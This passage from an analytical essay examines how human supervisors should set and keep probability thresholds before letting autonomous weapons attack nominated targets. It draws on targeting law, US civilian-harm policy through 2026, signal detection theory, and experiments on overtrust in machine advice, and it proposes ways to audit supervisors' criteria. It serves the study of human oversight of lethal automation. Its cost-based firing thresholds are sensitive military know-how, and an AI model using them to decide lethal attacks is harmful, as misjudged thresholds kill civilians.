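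A supervisor in the loop decides on each attack and so has to verify the target. A supervisor on the loop could claim to have decided nothing and to have only a duty to cancel the attack once a mistake becomes apparent. That duty would be much weaker, and only the software would check whether the man is holding a launcher. If the supervisor doesn't have to verify the target, whoever set the weapon to fire by itself must have had good grounds to expect its nominations to be right.

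Luban points out that the law doesn't specify how much danger soldiers must accept or define "feasible". Protecting troops can count as part of an attack's military advantage, which Kasher and Yadlin also emphasise. Commanders weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians near a lawful target, such as the builders on the next roof. But deliberately targeting a civilian is unlawful whatever the military advantage, so Article 50 governs doubt about whether the man himself is a civilian.

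That article gives no probability at which doubt ends, for practical reasons. The rule has to cover both a rifleman with a second to decide and a staff that has watched a house for weeks. Few soldiers in either position could tell an 89% probability from a 91% one, and a supervisor who watches the same video as the machine may be far too confident. States also disagree about how much doubt matters. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it stated that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops.

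The US used to reject the doubt rule. Its 2015 Law of War Manual, quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The US reversed this position in July 2023. Under the revised Manual, US forces must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers feasible precautions to verify targets. When it announced the change, the U.S. Department of Defense said commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of what they know.

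A former military lawyer objected, in a series of posts on the *2023 DOD Manual Revision* in Articles of War, that there is almost always some doubt about a target, and that the Manual doesn't specify how certain a commander must be to overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, also thought the revision left people unsure how to apply it. A supervisor who reads the Manual will learn to presume that the man on the rooftop is a civilian, but not how certain to be before dropping that presumption.

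### Self-defence on behalf of others

Soldiers can also fire under rules of self-defence, which depend on what a person is doing rather than whether he belongs to an enemy force. The public 2005 version of the US standing rules of engagement gives commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Hostile intent includes the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. The rules also cover the defence of other US forces.

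Moving the supervisor out of danger therefore doesn't remove self-defence as a reason to fire. If the man is aiming a launcher at US soldiers, a supervisor with authority to protect them may let the weapon attack him even if he is a civilian by trade. But the supervisor still has to decide whether the object is a launcher. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado acted in self-defence against a threat that did not exist.

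The word "imminent" can also be interpreted broadly. In Uruzgan, the ground commander feared an attack by vehicles that were probably hours away. A rule that allows fire against a threat that isn't immediate can allow an attack even when there is time for another look. The supervisor's distance from the danger doesn't prevent this unless the rules also require the supervisor to take that look.

### A limit on the cost of a miss

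Suppose a truck bomb would kill 20 soldiers, a mistaken attack would kill one innocent driver, and every life counts the same. If the only aim is to minimize expected deaths, a supervisor who can't wait should let the weapon fire when the chance that the driver is a bomber is above about 5%. Under this rule, the supervisor should let it fire even at a driver who is 90% likely to be harmless.

A doubt rule has to forbid at least some of these attacks, or it would add nothing to the cost rule. It therefore sets a floor below which the threshold can't fall, however harmful misses would be. The law doesn't specify the floor, but it is hard to see how an attacker could treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt and still attack him when he is more likely than not to be one. This suggests a floor of at least 50%. A defender of the troops could reply that what counts as doubt should depend on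 the stakes, so that weaker evidence is enough when more soldiers may die. Britain's statement tends to support this view. But taken far enough, it would again permit attacks on drivers who are probably harmless.

Setting the floor too high also does harm. The table applies different floors to the original machine and its ideal supervisor, assuming that only the troops are exposed and that waiting is impossible. Of the 1,000 people examined, 200 are gunmen.

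| Lowest probability at which the weapon may fire | Harmless people attacked | Gunmen left free |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (the cost rule alone) | 20 | 57 |
| 75% | 14 | 72 |
| 90% | 4 | 122 |
| 95% | 1 | 155 |

Raising the floor from 67% to 75% lets two or three gunmen escape for each harmless person it saves. Raising it from 90% to 95% lets about 13 escape for each person saved. At 95%, more than three-quarters of the gunmen escape, and soldiers who rely on this weapon for protection could fairly complain that the rule leaves them undefended.

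Kasher and Yadlin also object that Margalit and Walzer's position encourages terrorists to hide among civilians. A gunman who knew that supervisors needed 95% certainty could wrap his launcher to look like a pipe. Margalit and Walzer reply that civilians provide cover only because armies may not attack them, so any protection for civilians has this effect to some degree. Both points are correct. The possibility of disguise is a reason to measure how well supervisors recognise disguised weapons, and perhaps to require less than 95% certainty, but it doesn't make a man with an ordinary pipe any more dangerous.

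### US policy in late 2026

The 2023 revision was part of a wider American effort to reduce civilian deaths. In August 2022, the Pentagon had adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported that the military had mostly carried out seven of the objectives by February 2025 but had not fully achieved any of them by the end of September 2025. Two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme in February 2025. As of April 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision on the proposals, but parts of the military had already stopped funding a shared database and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

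The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The department's policy chief replied that reviews were under way, but did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure it met the legal requirements.

ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some part-time, and from 16 to one at Central Command. When Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting the programme in early 2025, none wanted to abolish it. He later promised in a speech "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The speech is weak evidence of what the rules now allow, because the rules for a particular operation are usually classified.

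In April 2026, Hegseth's policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported this. When ProPublica published its report in late August, a partial revival seemed likely but had not happened. In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the US was sending no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort.

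*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn and colleagues, 2026) states that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025. Most of those deaths came from two strikes in Yemen. In 2026, on the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports, the cause was outdated intelligence. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed, which is hard to judge without knowing what the missing staff would have checked.

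Central Command had warned Hegseth that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". In signal detection terms, it was warning of lower sensitivity. The staff gathered information about civilian life around possible targets, and sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes. One of them might know about the builders and their pipes. Without that information, a supervisor will more often either shoot civilians or fail to shoot enemies, however the army weighs its soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

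## Whether supervisors would keep to the calculated threshold

Even without any fear, a supervisor could know the calculated thresholds and still not act on them. A calm supervisor in Nevada who accepts the invented weights given earlier to each kind of error should let the weapon fire if the man on the rooftop is at least 67% likely to be a gunman when soldiers are in the street, or at least 95% likely when nobody is near him.

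### Adjusting too little for the costs

Psychologists test whether people take into account that one kind of error is worse than another by paying them more for one kind of correct answer. They then compare the threshold people adopt with the one that would earn the most. In a 1981 experiment, Alice Healy and Michael Kubovy had people guess whether a height belonged to a man or a woman. When one kind of correct answer paid more, people moved their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough to earn the most.

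The shortfall can be large. In a later experiment, eight people judged which of two overlapping groups a dot came from. They earned three cents per correct answer for one group and one cent for the other. To earn the most, they should have given the one-cent answer only when the evidence favoured it by more than 3 to 1. The typical person required only about 1.4 to 1 when the groups overlapped heavily and about 2.3 to 1 when they overlapped less. They had hundreds of practice trials with feedback.

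Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found the same thing in a much larger group. They recruited 319 people online and showed them two squares full of dots for a third of a second. Participants then chose the square with more dots. Sometimes a correct answer earned three points on one side but only one point on the other. At other times, participants read on the screen that one side was three times as likely to be correct.

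| What favoured one side | How far the median person moved the criterion | How far they should have moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the reward | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Three times the probability | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

People moved about a third of the way to the calculated threshold when rewards changed, and about three-quarters of the way when probabilities changed. This is a problem for a supervisor, because soldiers in the street change how much harm a miss would do but not the chance that the man is a gunman.

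There are two common explanations. One is that a slightly wrong criterion loses very little money, so people stop adjusting once they are roughly right. The loss is especially small when targets and non-targets are hard to tell apart, which fits the results with the dots. The other is that people also want to be correct, and when rewards are unequal, earning the most requires making more mistakes. On an empty street, an ideal supervisor with a 95% threshold vetoes about three-quarters of the real gunmen the machine nominates. Someone who takes pride in being right may find it hard to keep doing that.

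The table below applies this to the original machine and the supervisor from the rooftop example. The second supervisor's threshold is only a third of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from evidence of 1 to 1 to the evidence the cost rule requires. The counts are per 1,000 people examined.

| Who is at risk | Cost of a miss | Ideal supervisor | Supervisor who adjusts too little |
|---|---|---|---|
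| Twice as many soldiers | 1.0 | 33 harmless people attacked, 18 gunmen vetoed | 23 attacked, 32 vetoed |
| Soldiers | 0.5 | 20 attacked, 37 vetoed | 19 attacked, 39 vetoed |
| Nobody | 0.05 | 1 attacked, 137 vetoed | 9 attacked, 71 vetoed |

The second supervisor is too strict when many soldiers are at risk and too lax when none are. On the empty street, this supervisor does more harm than switching the weapon off would, with a penalty of about 12 compared with 9 for switching it off. Taking all the soldiers out of danger saves 32 harmless people with the ideal supervisor but only 14 with the second, so distance helps less than the cost rule suggests.

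The prediction about empty streets is firmer than the one about soldiers at risk. Suppose the supervisor makes three-quarters of the calculated adjustment for the machine's nomination but only a third of the adjustment for the consequences of errors, as people did with the dots. The weapon then attacks about 12 harmless people on the empty street instead of one. But it also attacks 25 instead of 20 when soldiers are at risk, so this supervisor is slightly too lax there as well.

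No lives were at stake in the dot task, and people might adjust their thresholds more when lives are. They might also adjust too much for soldiers they have been talking to for hours. The laboratory results are a reason to check for this error in a real control room, but I wouldn't use them to predict its size.

Supervisors may not keep to the threshold even if it is written into the rules. Zheng and colleagues also asked people to report high confidence only when they had at least a 75% chance of being right. Judging by the medians, people started doing so when the evidence supported only about a 60% chance. A supervisor ordered to approve attacks only at 75% certainty or above might sincerely try to follow the order and still approve them at a lower certainty.

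### Deferring to the machine

A supervisor also has to decide how much to trust the machine's opinion. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing.

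The robot disagreed with each participant in a random half of the 12 trials. It had said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know that its opinions were worthless.

| | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
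| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Nobody was in danger, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task wasn't particularly stressful. So people can abandon a correct judgement about whom to kill even when they aren't under threat themselves. However, the fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so the fall across all trials was roughly half as large.

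Participants may have had good reason to change their minds. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. They got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about four times in 12, and this one disagreed six times. Their mistake was believing the robot was good at the task. An army could correct that belief by telling supervisors the machine's hit and false-alarm rates.

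Participants were more willing to give up an identification of enemies than one of civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to hold back. If so, a supervisor who thinks the man is holding a pipe has some protection against a wrong nomination. But participants gave their own answer before hearing the robot's. The supervisor usually learns that the machine has classified the man as a gunman before looking at him properly, and may never form a separate opinion.

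Military training may help supervisors keep to the threshold. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an algorithm in the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

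It is misleading to compare these rates with Holbrook's, which are much higher. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages also count cases where the algorithm was right. For wrong advice alone, the rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. Even these include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had nothing to change. If people began with the right answer as often as they did in practice, the cadets gave it up after wrong advice about one time in ten and the public about one time in three.

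Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same rate as the public. This is poor evidence that cadets distrust accurate algorithms, because the figure appears to count everyone who kept their answer when the algorithm was right, including people who already agreed with it.

The cadets changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference. Supervisors should treat a machine in roughly the same way, relying on it more when it has been better tested.

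The different tasks may explain much of the gap between the two experiments' results. A cadet could check the wings against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had already disappeared. A supervisor with a clear picture is more like the cadet, but one who has six seconds and a few blurred pixels is more like Holbrook's participants, and may defer to the machine's classification when it is least reliable.

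Other recent work suggests that people don't always trust machines too much. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI decision-support system. The difference was largest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study finding that trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, what they think is at stake and the information on the screen. If trust depends on the stakes, danger to soldiers could change both how far a supervisor follows the machine and how much evidence the supervisor wants.

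Tiredness might matter too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a test of people who looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Their use of the software was reasonably well judged and did not change with fatigue, but tired people became more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor at the end of a night shift may therefore feel sure enough to meet a strict threshold without having better evidence.

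### When doing nothing lets the weapon fire

A supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon can let a wrong attack go ahead by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research, some of it from the 1990s, in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results were the same. If supervisors judge themselves this way, their criterion will depend on what the weapon does when they don't act.

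Suppose soldiers are in the street and a supervisor follows the cost rule perfectly, except for treating harm from doing nothing as half as bad as the same harm from pressing a button.

| Controls | Threshold the supervisor acts on | Harmless people attacked per 1,000 | Correct nominations stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, with no discount for doing nothing | 67% | 20 | 37 |
| In the loop: the weapon fires only on approval | 80% | 10 | 64 |
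| On the loop: the weapon fires unless stopped | 50% | 33 | 18 |

The same supervisor attacks more than three times as many harmless people when the weapon fires by default. The discount of a half is invented, but any discount makes the two arrangements differ in the same direction. This difference is separate from the problem of slow supervisors, because these supervisors always decide in time.

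People may not think about a veto this way. A gunman kills the soldiers after a wrong veto, whereas a weapon the army switched on kills a harmless man after a wrong attack. A supervisor might well feel more responsible for the harmless man's death, even without having touched the controls. That would weaken the effect of the default, and could even reverse it.

Neither Holbrook's experiment nor Kahn's can show whether supervisors would keep to the calculated threshold. Holbrook's participants had to choose between firing and withdrawing, so neither happened by default. Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants couldn't correct anything until they had received advice.

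Researchers could test the effect of the default directly by showing supervisors the same clips with the same time limit and changing only the controls. One group would have to press a button to approve each attack, a second would have to press a button to stop it, and a third would have to press one of the two buttons every time. If the third group's criterion lay between the other two, the default would be the likely cause of the difference. An army that found this could require supervisors to make an active choice whenever there was time.

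Some people would defend the discount on moral grounds, because they think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. That could justify a stricter threshold for attacks generally, but not a laxer one for weapons that fire by default, since the shot kills the man with the pipe whether the supervisor approved it or failed to stop it.

### Which mistake gets the blame

A supervisor may also worry about blame, and vetoing an attack could bring more of it than allowing one. If the supervisor spares a man who turns out to be a gunman and kills a soldier, the army will know within minutes who died, and it can check the weapon's log to see who stopped the attack and when. If the supervisor lets the weapon kill a man with a pipe, the army may record the dead man as a gunman. Even if it discovers the mistake, it could blame the software, the commander who switched it on or the person who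 wrote the briefing.

This is a hypothesis, and the cases described earlier give it mixed support. The Air Force inspector general found no misconduct in the Kabul strike. But four officers received reprimands after Uruzgan, and an army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer for failing to stop the missile that killed an American pilot. Perhaps investigators care less about whether someone acted than about who died and how visible the death was.

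The size of the effect would depend on how often each kind of mistake is discovered. In the rooftop example, a gunman who is left alone kills a soldier half the time. Suppose being blamed matters half as much to the supervisor as a death. If the supervisor always gets the blame for a dead soldier but for only one mistaken attack in ten, a miss is as bad to the supervisor as 0.75 deaths and a false alarm as bad as 1.05. The threshold falls from 67% to 58%, although the supervisor is in no physical danger and cares about the stranger as much as before.

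If the army also traced every mistaken attack, the weight given to a false alarm would rise to 1.5 and the threshold would return to 67%. Fear of blame therefore doesn't distort the decision if blame is proportional to the harm.

When soldiers are in the street, even the ideal supervisor vetoes attacks on 37 real gunmen per 1,000 people examined. If commanders punish each of these vetoes, supervisors will learn to approve more attacks. Commanders would judge supervisors more fairly by checking whether the evidence available at the time was above or below the threshold, and whether the supervisor's decisions over many cases are consistent with the right criterion.

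### Measuring a supervisor's criterion

When a supervisor vetoes an attack and the man walks away, usually nobody finds out whether he was a gunman. To measure a supervisor's criterion, an organisation would therefore need test cases with known answers, mixed with real ones so that supervisors can't pick them out. It could film actors on rooftops with pipes and dummy launchers, run the film through the real software, and keep the clips in which the software nominates someone as a target, so that the test set includes the software's mistakes.

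The test clips should have the same mix of right and wrong nominations that supervisors normally see. Otherwise, supervisors may notice the difference and adjust their criterion, or they may keep one that works on the street and score poorly on the test. For the original machine, 69% of the clips should show a gunman.

The organisation would count the right nominations the supervisor approves (hits) and the wrong ones (false alarms). These give d′, as before. Zheng and colleagues calculate the criterion as

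c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

which measures it from the midpoint between the two bell curves, instead of from the centre of the harmless people's curve. Multiplying c by d′ gives the natural logarithm of the evidence the supervisor requires. Multiplying that evidence by the odds after a nomination (2.25 for the original machine) gives the odds at which the supervisor lets the weapon fire.

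Suppose a supervisor watches the same clips twice, some weeks apart, and is told in one briefing that soldiers are in the street below and in the other that nobody is near.

| Briefing | Right nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | d′ | Threshold the supervisor acts on | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the street | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | 66% | 67% |
| Nobody near | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 82% | 95% |

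This hypothetical supervisor sees equally well in both cases and uses almost exactly the right threshold when soldiers are at risk. On the empty street, the supervisor's threshold is stricter, but not strict enough. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes the same basic comparison, between the criterion someone uses and the best one for their sensitivity. Without this comparison, an organisation might see the 11% and conclude that the supervisor was being careful.

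If the supervisor had acted on a threshold of 40% with soldiers present, the harms weighed in the calculation wouldn't be enough to explain it. Fear for the soldiers could explain it, but so could loyalty to them, concern about blame, or a belief that men on rooftops near soldiers are usually gunmen. Asking supervisors before each set of clips how likely they think an attack is would help to separate that belief from the other explanations. The experiment with shocks to a teammate could then test for fear more directly.

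The test could also show some clips without the machine's label, to measure how much the label changes supervisors' decisions. Asking supervisors for their own judgement before the label appears would show whether that order makes them less likely to defer to the machine. If the organisation started to investigate vetoes and attacks in the same way, it could then repeat the test to see whether blame had been affecting anyone's criterion.

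Testing whether supervisors keep to a strict threshold takes many test cases. An ideal supervisor on the empty street approves only 1.4% of wrong nominations, or about one in 70. In a test with 62 wrong nominations, many such supervisors would approve none, and the formula doesn't work with a rate of zero. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with 50 trials for each kind of cue, and had to use a substitute formula for 52 to 70 people in each condition. A few hundred wrong nominations per supervisor, spread over several months, would be more realistic.

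Hidden tests during live operations are risky because a supervisor might mistake a real nomination for a test, or be busy with a test when a real nomination arrives. Exercises with the weapon disconnected avoid these problems, but supervisors who know the soldiers are imaginary may not treat them like real ones. An organisation could run most of its tests in exercises and insert a few into quiet periods on real shifts to check whether the results match.

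For on-the-loop weapons, the test also has to distinguish supervisors who chose to let the weapon fire from those who were too slow or weren't looking. Supervisors could press a key as soon as they notice each nomination, and the software could record late vetoes separately. A supervisor who looks at every wrong nomination and lets 25% of them through may need a different criterion, while one who never saw half of them needs more time or fewer screens.
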